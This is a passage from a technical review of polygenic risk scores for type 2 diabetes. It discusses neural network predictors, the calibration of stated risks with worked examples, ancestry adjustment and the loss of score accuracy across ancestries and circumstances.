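Immune diseases may be the most favourable case for neural networks. Much of their genetic risk comes from one cluster of immune genes on chromosome 6, where effects are large and LD is strong, so both real interactions and joint tags should be easier to detect. The genetic risk of type 2 diabetes is spread over many small effects across the genome, so a network's success with coeliac disease or psoriasis would be weak evidence that it can predict diabetes.

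Newer designs build in biological knowledge to reduce what the network has to learn. PRS-Net, described in *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning*, calculates a PRS for each gene and then combines these scores using a map of known gene interactions. It outperformed several standard PRS methods on eight diseases, none of them type 2 diabetes. The improvement may not come from modeling interactions, because grouping variants by gene could help on its own.

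*A genotype-phenotype transformer to assess and explain polygenic risk* describes a model, built by the Ideker laboratory in San Diego, that passes information from variants to genes to larger biological systems. The laboratory tested how well it detects interactions in simulated data for 400,000 people. The model recovered about 10% of the interacting pairs at a precision of 50%. If 100 pairs really interacted, it would list about 20 pairs, and half of those would be wrong. Doctors should not use an interaction reported by such a model to explain a patient's risk.

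*Single-cell polygenic risk scores dissect cellular and molecular heterogeneity of complex human diseases* applied a method called scPRS to type 2 diabetes in UK Biobank. The method uses measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible in individual pancreas cells. The researchers gave one of the competing PRS methods the same accessibility data. Without such a control, a test cannot show whether an improvement comes from the model or from the additional data.

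*PRANA* avoids the problem that Kelemen and colleagues ran into by keeping a published PRS frozen and adding the output of a small network to it, so the network only has to learn a correction. It is designed to adapt scores to other ancestry groups.

In October 2026, Xinhua's *Researchers in Australia develop AI tool to assess stroke risk* (2026) reported that a transformer from the University of Technology Sydney was more accurate than previous genetic tools. The model linked 18 variants to ischaemic stroke, and people in its highest-risk group had a 22% higher chance of stroke than those in the lower-risk group, which is a small difference. Xinhua does not name the study, but the model it describes closely resembles MetaGeno, from the same university, which had the same 22% gap between its top and bottom thirds.

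### Why sequence models do not predict a person's diabetes risk

A DNA sequence model such as AlphaGenome may predict that a variant reduces a gene's activity in pancreas cells by 10%. To turn this into a diabetes risk, someone must find out whether lower activity of that gene raises or lowers the risk, and by how much, and then do the same for the person's other variants. The DNA sequence alone doesn't contain this information about disease, so it has to come from people whose diagnoses are known, as the weights of a PRS do.

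A sequence model can also be accurate without helping to distinguish people. Suppose one gene has an average activity of 10 units and another 1,000, and people differ from these averages by a few percent. A model that predicted each gene's average for everyone would achieve an almost perfect correlation across genes, because the genes differ so much. Its correlation across people for any one gene would be undefined, because its prediction would be the same for everyone. A developer who cites accuracy across genes has not shown that the model can tell two patients apart, so an auditor should ask for results across people, one gene at a time.

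Kelemen and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be more useful for describing what variants do, which researchers can then use to refine the weights of a PRS. They note that this has already worked for autism. This approach would use functional epistasis, which is plentiful within DNA sequences, without requiring statistical epistasis in the population.

Phenformer is the most relevant test for diabetes because it predicts a person's disease risk from DNA sequence. *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models* combined its predictions with those of each of five PRS methods for six diseases, including type 2 diabetes. In people of mixed ancestry, the combination predicted significantly better than the PRS method alone in 87% of disease-method pairs, and the average improvement in AUC across diseases was up to 4.2%. In people of non-European ancestry, the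 corresponding figures were 97% and up to 11.2%.

These gains suggest that Phenformer added information the scores lacked, even though it was trained on only about 3% of the genome. They do not show that it could replace a PRS. Combining ordinary diabetes scores also tends to improve predictions, so a stricter test would compare PRS plus Phenformer with PRS plus a second PRS in the same people.

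## Calibration of stated risks

A system with a high AUC ranks people well but can still predict their risks inaccurately. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, among people with a predicted ten-year risk of 20%, about 20% should develop diabetes within ten years. If only 10% do, a doctor who offers treatment at a predicted risk of 20% will treat many people too early.

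### Measures of calibration

The simplest check, called calibration in the large, compares the number of cases that occurred with the number expected, which is the sum of everyone's predicted risks. If the predicted risks of 1,000 people add up to 240 and 120 of them develop diabetes, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.5, so the predictions were on average twice as high as they should have been.

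A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. To find them, an auditor sorts people by predicted risk, divides them into groups, and plots each group's observed frequency against its average prediction. The result is a calibration curve, and for a well-calibrated system it follows the diagonal. The calibration slope condenses the curve into one number. The auditor estimates it by fitting this equation to people's outcomes:

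log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope, b, is 1 when the predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, meaning that high risks are overstated and low risks are understated.

In the invented example below, four models make predictions for the same 1,000 people, split into quarters by risk.

| | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter | Observed / expected | Slope | AUC |
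|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed diabetes | 4% | 8% | 12% | 24% | | | |
| Model A | 4% | 8% | 12% | 24% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Model B | 8% | 16% | 24% | 48% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Model C | 2% | 5% | 10% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Model D | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 1.0 | None | 0.50 |

Model B doubles each of Model A's risks, which leaves the AUC unchanged at 0.69. Model C also has an AUC of 0.69 and predicts the right number of cases, but it exaggerates the differences in risk between people. Model D gives everyone the average risk, so it predicts the right number of cases but doesn't separate people at higher risk from those at lower risk. Neither good discrimination nor good calibration is therefore evidence of the other.

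### From a score to an absolute risk

A polygenic score has no calibration until someone converts it into a probability of disease. The conversion takes four steps, and an error in any of them carries through to the risk the patient sees.

A laboratory standardises a raw score by comparing it with a reference population. With the wrong reference, everyone in a group can appear to have a high score. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues avoided this problem by standardising the D-PRISM scores separately within each validation cohort, which made the average zero in every cohort. A laboratory with one patient's sample can't do this, so it has to choose a reference in advance.

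**Applying the effect size.** For a person z SDs above average, the laboratory multiplies the odds of disease by the odds ratio per SD raised to the power z. The odds ratio must match the person's ancestry, the outcome and the other variables in the model. D-PRISM's odds ratio of 2.36 in Europeans is for existing cases of diabetes. For new cases, after adjustment for nine clinical factors, including parental history and BMI, the score's hazard ratio in Europeans was 1.81. A laboratory that multiplied a clinical risk by 2.36 would probably count some of the inherited risk twice.

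Even within one population, a single effect size may not fit everyone. *Beyond predictive R2* examined 25 measured traits in UK Biobank. For 22 of them, the score's effect in some part of the trait's range differed from the overall estimate by a factor of at least 1.2.

The laboratory needs to anchor the result to incidence, the rate at which people of the same age and sex as the person tested develop diabetes. *Laboratory perspectives in the development of polygenic risk scores for disease* stresses that this rate must come from the person's own population. The laboratory should also set the risk for an average score slightly below the average risk, because the highest scorers pull the average risk up.

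Research samples are often a poor source for the baseline. Ge and colleagues tested their 2022 score in GenHAT, a study of Black participants in a blood pressure trial, where 2,776 of 5,498 people had diabetes. The top 2% of scorers had 2.70 times the odds of everyone else. Since about half the sample had diabetes, this implies a risk of roughly 73% for the top scorers. Ge and colleagues recalculated the figure for a population in which 12.5% of people have diabetes, and it fell to 26%. The correction is simple if the true prevalence is known:

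population odds = sample odds × (odds of disease in the population / odds of disease in the sample)

Risk estimates can also be miscalibrated when they come from a cohort that was not selected by disease. In *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*, Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues on the eMERGE team (2024) warn that participation bias in UK Biobank can skew results. Its volunteers are healthier than the public. If 6% of volunteers but 9% of the public developed diabetes within ten years, a model calibrated to the volunteers would have an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.5 in the public.

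Using medical records can cause the opposite error, because doctors are more likely to test people they are worried about. Everyone in the group that Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues followed had at least two outpatient glucose measurements, and 2,074 of the 17,920 people developed diabetes over a median of 7.4 years.

**Allow for competing death.** Someone who dies of a heart attack at 70 can't develop diabetes at 75. If people develop diabetes at a rate λ and die without it at a rate μ, the share who develop it within t years is:

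risk = λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t))

At a diabetes rate of 2% a year, the ten-year risk is 18.1% if nobody dies. With a death rate of 0.5% a year, typical of late middle age, the risk is 17.7%, so ignoring deaths changes the estimate little. With a death rate of 5% a year, it is 14.4%. The error grows with the length of the period. Over 30 years, the same diabetes rate gives a risk of 45% without deaths and 31% with a death rate of 3% a year, so a "lifetime risk" that ignores deaths can be far too high.

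The usual Kaplan–Meier survival curve treats people who die as if they had merely left the study and might still develop diabetes, so it doesn't give a patient's actual chance of developing the disease. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues used such curves to compare people with high and low scores, which is a reasonable use.

### A wrong effect size, worked through

Suppose a company builds a risk calculator with D-PRISM's odds ratio for people of European ancestry, 2.36 per SD, and sells it to people of African ancestry, for whom the odds ratio is 1.73. Suppose also that the company has the right reference population and knows that the risk at the average score is 10%.

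A risk of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.111. For someone 2 SDs above average, the calculator multiplies those odds by 2.36², or 5.57, which gives odds of 0.62 and a risk of 38%. The correct multiplier is 1.73², or 2.99, which gives odds of 0.33 and a risk of 25%.

| Score | Stated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| −2 SD | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| −1 SD | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |
| +1 SD | 21% | 16% |
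| +2 SD | 38% | 25% |

The calibration slope is the log of the correct odds ratio divided by the log of the one the calculator uses, ln 1.73 / ln 2.36 = 0.55 / 0.86, or about 0.64. The calculator therefore overstates risk for high scorers and understates it for low scorers. Its AUC is about 0.65, the same as it would be with the correct odds ratio, so tests of discrimination would not reveal the error.

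The total number of cases would reveal only part of it. Among 10,000 people whose scores follow a bell curve, the calculator predicts about 1,255 cases and about 1,107 occur, a ratio of 0.88. The company could lower everybody's odds by the same factor until the totals agreed, but it would still tell people at +2 SD that their risk was 35%. It has to correct the slope as well:

corrected log-odds = −0.80 + 0.64 × stated log-odds

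A stated risk of 38% has log-odds of −0.48. The formula turns this into −1.1, which is a risk of 25%.

Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each ancestry group, so they avoided the company's mistake. But they report no observed-to-expected ratio, calibration curve or calibration slope in either the paper or its methods appendix. Their results support using the D-PRISM scores to rank people, but anyone who converts the scores into percentages needs separate evidence that the percentages are right.

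Ge and colleagues checked calibration by dividing the eMERGE participants into tenths by score, and found that predicted and observed risks largely agreed. However, they pooled all the ancestry groups for this check, and 79% of the participants were European. The odds ratio per SD was 1.96 in Europeans and 1.54 in people of African ancestry, so a model using the European figure would have a calibration slope of about 0.64 in the African ancestry group, as in the worked example.

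A pooled calibration curve could easily hide an overestimate of risk in one group. If a model predicted a 38% risk for everyone at +2 SD, but the true risk was 38% for 79% of them and 25% for the rest, the observed frequency would be about 35%. That is close enough to the prediction to look like good calibration on a graph. An auditor should therefore draw a separate curve for each group.

### Shifted scores and ancestry adjustment

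The worked example assumed the right reference population. If a group's average score is half an SD above the reference average, everyone in the group gets a standardised score 0.5 higher than they would if compared with their own group's average. Some of this shift may reflect a real difference in risk, but Lennon and colleagues point out that differences in allele frequency and LD also produce it.

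Both eMERGE papers remove the shift with principal components. The method predicts the average score, and the spread of scores, for people at any position on those components. In Lennon and colleagues' version:

expected score: μ = α₀ + α₁PC₁ + α₂PC₂ + …

variance: σ² = exp(β₀ + β₁PC₁ + β₂PC₂ + …)

adjusted score = (raw score − μ) / σ

The α's and β's were estimated from All of Us participants, many of them of mixed ancestry, and then fixed. The laboratory compares each new patient with people of similar genetic background, without having to assign anyone to a group.

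The variance equation matters because eMERGE uses the same cutoff for everyone. Without adjustment, a group whose average was half an SD too high would have 6% above the 98th percentile instead of 2%. A group with the right average but a 20% larger SD would have about 4%. Lennon and colleagues found that the spread of some scores, such as the one for high cholesterol, depended strongly on ancestry.

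The adjustment can't correct a wrong slope, because its equations contain no information about who has diabetes. The table below adds a shift of half an SD to the worked example.

| Position within own group | True risk | Stated, no adjustment | Stated, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 SD | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| +2 SD | 25% | 49% | 38% |

After the adjustment, the predicted risk is correct for the average person and less exaggerated for a person at +2 SD. The prediction for a low scorer gets worse, because the shift it removed had been offsetting part of the slope error.

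The method that Lennon and colleagues call "ancestry calibration" makes the distribution of scores similar across ancestries. The name is easily confused with calibration of risk. They checked the method in the first 2,500 participants by counting how many had a high score for each condition, and the counts largely matched expectations. This is evidence that the right number of people cross the cutoff, but the check did not measure how many of them will become ill.

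### One label for unequal risks

The eMERGE report labels participants "high risk" or "not high risk" for each condition instead of giving a percentage. For type 2 diabetes, the threshold for "high risk" is the 98th percentile of the adjusted score. Calibration is still a problem without a percentage, because the same label corresponds to different levels of risk in different people.

| Ancestry | Odds ratio, above the cutoff against below it | Share with diabetes overall | Share with diabetes above the cutoff |
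|---|---|---|---|
| European | 4.21 | 10.0% | 26% |
| African American | 2.55 | 12.5% | 21% in eMERGE, 26% to 34% in three other cohorts |
| Hispanic | 6.87 | 13.1% | 43% |
| Asian | 4.58 | 13.7% | 36% to 38% |

Lennon and colleagues report the odds ratios, and the shares come from Ge and colleagues, who adjusted them to each population's prevalence. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues quote slightly different odds ratios for the same cutoff, 4.44 in European and 2.35 in African ancestry. The Hispanic figures are very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 3.11 to 15.15 for the odds ratio. In a fourth, much smaller Black cohort, the share was only 7%.

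In relative terms, the label predicts diabetes much less strongly for African American participants than for European ones. The two groups are closer in absolute terms because diabetes is more common among African Americans. An absolute risk would therefore be more useful to doctors than the odds ratios or the label alone. They might conclude from the odds ratios that the label hardly matters for an African American patient, or assume, if they saw only the label, that it meant the same for everyone.

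The network decided against estimating a separate effect for each ancestry because patients would have had to report their ancestry accurately, each report would have needed several versions, and there would have been no good answer for people of mixed ancestry. Lennon and colleagues acknowledge that an absolute risk based on age would be more useful clinically, but add that data on age of onset are lacking for many important conditions.

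Until such figures are available, a report could at least give the approximate share of people above the cutoff who have the disease, with its uncertainty, for populations like the patient's. An auditor can test a label in the same way, by comparing how often the disease occurs among people given that label in each group. The shares above describe people who already had diabetes, so they would not be enough for a label presented as a forecast of the disease.

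### Calibration within groups

A model that is well calibrated across a population can be badly calibrated within income groups, as it can within ancestry groups. In *Calibrated prediction intervals for polygenic scores across diverse contexts*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2024) fitted a type 2 diabetes model in All of Us using a polygenic score, age, sex, BMI and ten principal components. Of the 4,662 people with a predicted risk between 25% and 35%, 30.9% had diabetes, close to the 30% midpoint of that range. The rate was 32.7% in the lowest income bracket but 18.1% in the highest. The 18.1% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so it is too far from 30% to be chance.

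Hou and colleagues then added income to the model and let the score's effect vary with it, and the predictions became accurate in every income group. They think income stands in for things like diet and exercise, and it probably doesn't cause the difference itself.

A model can pass this test for income and fail it for a characteristic nobody examined, so an auditor should choose which groups to test before seeing the results. The correction also depends on whether the people used for recalibration resemble future patients, as Hou and colleagues assume, both in their circumstances and in how those circumstances affect the disease.

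### Prediction intervals

For a measured trait such as cholesterol, a system can state a range instead of a single value. A 90% prediction interval is calibrated if it contains the true value for 90% of people. Hou and colleagues' method, CalPred, lets the width of the interval depend on the person:

interval = predicted value ± 1.645 × σ, where σ depends on age, sex, ancestry, income and other circumstances

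In UK Biobank, predictions of LDL cholesterol were less accurate for older people. Prediction intervals of a single width contained the true value for 93% of the youngest fifth of participants and 86% of the oldest fifth. CalPred's intervals, which were wider for older people, contained the true value for about 90% of each group.

A rival method, PredInterval, sets its intervals using the size of prediction errors in people outside the training data, without assuming that those errors follow a bell curve, according to *Optimizing phenotype scale improves genetic analyses in large-scale biobanks*. The developers of PredInterval and CalPred have reported conflicting results. *CalPred yields calibrated intervals for polygenic risk prediction*, a 2026 preprint, defends CalPred and notes that PredInterval focuses on calibration across all individuals together. The cholesterol results show why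 that may not be enough, since a method's intervals can contain the true value for 90% of people overall but for a smaller share of older people. PredInterval's users can reduce this problem by calibrating it separately in each group.

Prediction intervals are less useful for diabetes because a person either develops it or doesn't, and an interval that covered both outcomes would give the patient no information. For diseases, CalPred therefore produces a single probability, and in Hou and colleagues' data an ordinary logistic regression with the same information did about as well.

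A report might give a risk of 20%, with a range of 15% to 27%. Such a range usually describes uncertainty in the score, which comes from imprecise weights. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2021) found that this uncertainty was large enough in UK Biobank to affect which individuals count as high risk. Their method can give well-calibrated ranges for people similar to the training participants, but the ranges are less reliable for others. In simulations, *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* found that 90% intervals contained the true genetic value 89.7% of the time for the tenth of people genetically closest to the training data, and 82.4% of the time for the furthest tenth. The simulations assumed that variants had the same effects in everyone, so real coverage may be worse.

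A narrow range can also give false confidence because it does not account for an outdated incidence figure or an odds ratio from the wrong population. In the worked example, the wrong odds ratio alone can turn a 25% risk into 38%.

### Neural networks that state probabilities

A neural network's output already looks like a probability, so developers may skip the conversion steps that a polygenic score requires. But the output reflects how common the disease was in the training data.

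MetaGeno's developers trained the stroke network on a balanced sample. Unless they rescaled the output afterwards, an output of 80% would mean odds of 4 in that sample but only about 0.10 in the full cohort, which is a risk of 9%. MetaGeno's AUC of 0.81 also conflicts with its hazard ratios. If its predictions were spread widely enough to match that AUC, but the hazard ratio of 2.14 for the top 1% is correct, its calibration slope would be only about 0.2.

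Overfitting can also make a flexible network's predictions too extreme. Training usually adjusts the network to assign a high probability to each participant's outcome. Once the network has begun to fit patterns specific to those participants, further training can improve that fit by pushing predictions towards 100% for cases and 0% for everyone else. Those patterns don't hold in new patients, so the predictions for them are too extreme and the calibration slope falls below 1. A weighted sum with too many poorly estimated weights has the same problem, which is one reason methods such as PRS-CS shrink the weights.

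Evidence on how often this happens in genomic networks is limited. The gains described in the previous section were mostly in AUC or r², which don't measure whether a stated risk of 20% is right. Hou and colleagues' logistic regression overstated the risk of people with high incomes, so we can't assume that networks are always worse calibrated than regression.

Developers can often correct an overconfident network without retraining it. They run it on people whose data weren't used in training, estimate a and b from the calibration equation, and apply them to every later prediction. Temperature scaling, a common version in machine learning, changes only the spread. Either correction keeps people in the same order as long as b is positive, so the AUC doesn't change. The auditor must then test the corrected predictions in another group, because a correction will look good in the people used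 to estimate it. Each correction applies to only one version of the network and one population, so the developer must estimate it again after an update or before offering the system somewhere new.

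## Accuracy across ancestries and circumstances

Portability is how well a predictor keeps its accuracy in people unlike those in its training data. Geneticists often express it as relative accuracy, which is the share of variation a score explains in a new group divided by the share it explains in people like the training participants. A score trained on Europeans that explains 10% of the variation in Europeans and 4% in South Asians has a relative accuracy of 40% in South Asians. Most research on portability concerns ancestry, but a diabetes score can also predict less well in 75-year-olds than in 45-year-olds of the same ancestry.

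### Why scores lose accuracy

Many variants in a polygenic score only mark harmful variants nearby, so the score's accuracy depends on linkage disequilibrium (LD), the correlation between variants. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*. Suppose a marker has a squared correlation of 0.8 with the harmful variant in the population that supplied the weights, and 0.6 in another population. The marker then explains 25% less variation in the second population (1 − 0.6/0.8), even though the harmful variant has the same effect in both.

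Allele frequencies matter because a variant can only distinguish between people who differ in it. A variant with a weight (β) of 0.30 contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of a score, which is 0.038 in a population where the allele frequency (p) is 30%, but only 0.009 in one where it is 5%. Each carrier has the same extra risk in both populations, but the second has far fewer carriers. Frequency differences can also improve a score's accuracy in non-European populations. In Wang and colleagues' test of a cholesterol score, one variant with a large effect had a frequency of 3% in Europeans and 16% in people of African ancestry. Removing it cut the score's relative accuracy in the African ancestry group from 40% to 16%.

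A score also misses any variant that the training data lack. People of African ancestry tend to have fewer neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, partly because of a variant called Duffy-null, which is so rare in white British people that a neutrophil score trained on them leaves it out. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (2023), Ding and colleagues tested such a score on patients in Los Angeles. Patients who were genetically further from the training participants had slightly lower neutrophil counts on average, but higher scores.

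For diabetes, some variants are missing for technical reasons. The African American GWAS that Ge and colleagues used for their 2022 score covered only about 2.5 million variants. D-PRISM's new variant list represents about seven times as many of the less common variants (frequencies of 1% to 5%) in people of African ancestry as the standard list.

An allele's effect can depend on circumstances. An allele that limits insulin production might do little harm in a lean person and much more in someone whose weight has made them resistant to insulin. A GWAS in a population with little obesity would then underestimate the allele's effect in a population where obesity is common. Georgia Tech's *Beyond DNA* (2026) describes a study of more than 400,000 people in UK Biobank that found widespread interactions between polygenic risk and people's surroundings and habits. In the study, people with low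 genetic risk in disadvantaged environments had disease risks similar to those of people with high genetic risk in better-resourced ones. That comparison alone isn't evidence of an interaction, because it would also hold if genetic and environmental risks just added together.

Small GWAS produce noisy weights. A common approximation for the accuracy of a score, meaning its squared correlation with people's true genetic susceptibility, is

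accuracy = Nh² / (Nh² + M)

Here N is the number of people in the GWAS, h² is the heritability (the share of variation in the trait that the variants explain), and M is the number of independent stretches of the genome. If h² is 0.2 and M is 60,000, a GWAS of 1.5 million people gives an accuracy of 0.83, and one of 82,000 gives 0.21. The formula is rough for diseases, because a study with few cases is less informative than its total size suggests. A small GWAS in one group prevents researchers from building a better score for that group than a European one, but it does not make the European score less accurate there.

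### Apportioning the loss

Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They showed that relative accuracy is approximately a product of three terms:

relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × (effect of LD and allele frequencies)

The first term is the squared correlation between the variants' true effects in the two populations, and the second is the ratio of the trait's heritabilities. Reference genomes are enough to estimate the third. The researchers could therefore calculate how much accuracy a score would lose if only LD and frequencies differed, and compare that with the observed loss.

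They built scores for eight traits from 313,284 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, using only variants that reached genome-wide significance, and tested the scores in other participants.

| Ancestry of test participants | Average relative accuracy | Share of the loss explained by LD and frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 72% | 37% |
| East Asian | 64% | 57% |
| African | 24% | 86% |

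For type 2 diabetes, the loss of accuracy was statistically significant only in the African ancestry group, where differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies explained about 82% of it. The standard error was 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from just over half to nearly all.

Linkage disequilibrium (LD) seems to matter more than allele frequencies. In simulations, ignoring LD roughly doubled the predicted relative accuracy in people of African ancestry. Simulated relative accuracy in this group was only 46%, even though every harmful variant had the same effect in everyone. A score's poor performance in a group is therefore not evidence that the disease has different genetic causes in that group.

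The study may understate the role of environment because all the participants lived in the United Kingdom, so their environments probably differed less than those of people on different continents. It also covered only common variants, and its method is hard to apply to people of mixed ancestry. Wang and colleagues' averages suggest that identifying the harmful variants themselves would help people of African ancestry most. For South Asians, LD and frequencies explain well under half of the loss. According to *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025), which uses the same measure, a share below 100% points to additional causes, such as lower heritability in the new group or variants whose effects differ.

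### D-PRISM's results by ancestry

Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues compared three kinds of diabetes score in each ancestry group. The matched score uses weights from the group's own GWAS, the European-derived score uses weights from the European GWAS, and the multi-ancestry score combines all five. The incremental AUC ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the validation cohorts.

| Ancestry group | Odds ratio per SD, matched | Odds ratio per SD, European-derived | Odds ratio per SD, multi-ancestry | Incremental AUC, matched | Incremental AUC, multi-ancestry |
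|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African or African American | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Admixed American | 1.64 | 3.07 | 2.82 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.06–0.09 |
| East Asian | 2.19 | Below 2.19 | 2.45 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.04–0.17 |
| European | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 0.07–0.14 | 0.07–0.14 |
| South Asian | 1.61 | 2.21 | 2.23 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.06–0.10 |

European weights beat matched ones in three groups because the matched GWAS were small. The approximation for a score's accuracy shows how this can happen. With the same h² and M as before, the European GWAS of 1,486,934 people gives an accuracy of 0.83 in Europeans. If half of that is lost in any other group, leaving 0.42, a matched GWAS would need about 210,000 people to do better. The African, Admixed American and South Asian GWAS were smaller than this, with between 82,000 and 129,000 people, while the East Asian one was larger, with about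 401,000. The values for h², M and the loss are only illustrative, but they reproduce the pattern that D-PRISM found.

Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues conclude that weights borrowed from another ancestry's GWAS are better only when that GWAS is "orders of magnitude" larger. In their data, the European GWAS was 12 to 18 times the size of the three small ones, or about one order of magnitude larger, and a little under four times the size of the East Asian one.

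The multi-ancestry score had a higher odds ratio than the matched score in every group, but not always a higher one than the European-derived score. The European-derived score's odds ratio was about the same in the African ancestry group (1.75, against 1.73 for the multi-ancestry score) and higher in the Admixed American group (3.07 against 2.82). The multi-ancestry score still had the higher incremental AUC in both groups.

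These measures can disagree because an odds ratio per SD depends on what makes the score vary. In a group of mixed ancestry, some of the variation in a European-derived score may reflect how much European ancestry each person has, which the model already accounts for through the principal components. Suppose two scores separate cases from non-cases equally well among people of similar background, each with an odds ratio of 2.5 per SD. If 30% of the second score's variance in the whole group follows ancestry, its overall SD is larger and its odds ratio per overall SD rises to 3.0, even though it discriminates no better. This could explain the D-PRISM result, though the researchers did not test it.

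Odds ratios are therefore a poor way to rank the groups. The Admixed American group has the highest odds ratio in the table, but the score added less to AUC in that group than in the best European cohorts. Similarly, the diabetes score in *The contribution of functional HNF1A variants and polygenic susceptibility* (2022) had a higher odds ratio in people of African ancestry (1.70) than in Europeans (1.61), but explained more of the variation in Europeans.

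Comparing ancestries within one cohort is fairer. In All of Us, the multi-ancestry score had an incremental AUC of 0.143 in Europeans, 0.086 in Admixed Americans, 0.074 in East Asians, 0.061 in South Asians and 0.041 in people of African ancestry. The score added more than three times as much to the AUC in Europeans as in people of African ancestry, although some of that gap may come from differences in age or in how well the other variables predicted diabetes.

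The consortium also compared its joint modelling of the five GWAS with merging them into one and using a European LD panel. Joint modelling was significantly better in the Admixed American, East Asian and European groups. In the African ancestry group, which had the least accurate predictions, the incremental AUC was 0.041 with joint modelling and 0.038 with the merged GWAS, but the difference was not significant.

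### Accuracy and genetic distance

A score's average accuracy in an ancestry group hides variation among the group's members. To measure this variation, Ding and colleagues calculated each person's genetic distance from the training data, defined as the straight-line distance from the centre of the training participants on 20 principal components. They then estimated how accurately a score would capture each person's genetic susceptibility, given the uncertainty in the weights for the variants that person carries.

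The team trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. Accuracy fell steadily as genetic distance from the training data increased, with an average correlation of −0.95. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the tenth furthest from the training data than for the closest tenth. For height, average accuracy was 0.71 for both the furthest tenth of European Americans and the closest tenth of Hispanic patients. About 6% of patients did not fit any ancestry group, and accuracy for height in these patients ranged from 0.21 to 0.63.

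These accuracies are upper limits from a model that assumes each variant has the same effect in everyone, and the model accounts for some of the smoothness of the decline. But Ding and colleagues also compared the height score with patients' measured heights. The agreement between the two fell almost as steadily across bins of increasing distance, with a correlation of −0.92 between distance and agreement.

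Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, found less encouraging results for individuals. They built scores from 336,923 white British participants and compared predictions with measurements in 69,500 other people in UK Biobank. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individuals' squared errors. Across the 15 traits studied, the Townsend index, which measures how deprived a person's area is, explained about as much of this variation as genetic distance did, and for most traits it explained more.

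The two studies are compatible. Suppose half the sample is close to the training data and half is far from it, and a score explains 20% of the variation in height in the close group and 5% in the far group. If the variance of height is 1 in both groups, the average squared error is 0.80 in the close group and 0.95 in the far group. But errors vary so much within each group that distance would explain only about 0.4% of the variation in squared error. Even though the score is only a quarter as accurate in the far group, knowing a person's distance would barely help predict the error for that person. An auditor can use distance to find groups for whom a system works badly, but a short distance doesn't guarantee that an individual's prediction is right.

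For 11 of the 15 traits, average errors were larger in more deprived areas, and this arithmetic does not account for that. An audit of genetics alone would therefore miss part of the problem.

The decline in accuracy also differs between traits. Height followed the expected pattern, but scores for white blood cell counts lost nearly all their accuracy at short distances. When the researchers re-estimated the effects of variants in people fairly close to the training data, 31.7% of the effects in the lymphocyte score changed direction, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. An average over many traits may therefore be a poor guide to how accuracy declines for diabetes scores.

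For type 2 diabetes, the researchers flagged everyone whose score would be in the top quarter of the white British participants. Surprisingly, precision was roughly constant at medium and large distances, while recall (the detection rate) generally rose. The same pattern can arise when a score stops working, as the invented example below shows, so it does not necessarily mean that accuracy improved.

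| | Near the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 6% | 11% |
| People flagged | 25% | 50% |
| Recall | 45% | 50% |
| Precision | 11% | 11% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.50 |

In the distant group, the scores are higher for everyone and unrelated to diabetes. Recall rises because the cutoff flags more people, and precision holds up because diabetes is more common. Wang and colleagues do not establish whether this happened in UK Biobank, but the example shows why an auditor needs the AUC within each group as well as precision and recall. An ancestry adjustment like the one eMERGE uses would remove the shift in scores without making them more informative.

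Genetic distance may also be less useful for predicting the accuracy of scores trained on non-European populations. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) tested scores for whether people start smoking. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for the score trained on Europeans but only −0.33 for the one trained on people of African ancestry.

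### Differences within an ancestry group

Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, described differences in accuracy that ancestry does not explain. Diabetes scores also show such differences. *Polygenic scores, diet quality, and type 2 diabetes risk* (2022) applied one score to three US cohorts of nurses and other health professionals. The score's hazard ratio per SD was 1.26 and 1.23 in two of the cohorts, but 1.46 in the third, which had recruited younger women.

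The largest study of this question for diabetes is *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations* (Guo, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which covered 244,637 people with diabetes and 637,891 without. The team first compared four scores, including two it had built from larger and more diverse GWAS than Ge and colleagues had used in 2022. The 2022 score still did slightly better in most groups, although the margins of error overlapped, so the team used it for the rest of the study.

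The table gives the odds ratios for all populations combined. The last column converts them to AUCs with the bell-curve formula, to show how much the differences matter for ranking people.

| Group | Odds ratio per SD | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or under | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| Aged 50 to 60 | 1.85 | 0.67 |
| Aged 60 to 70 | 1.81 | 0.66 |
| Over 70 | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| Men | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| Women | 1.74 | 0.65 |
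| Without hypertension | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| With hypertension | 1.83 | 0.67 |
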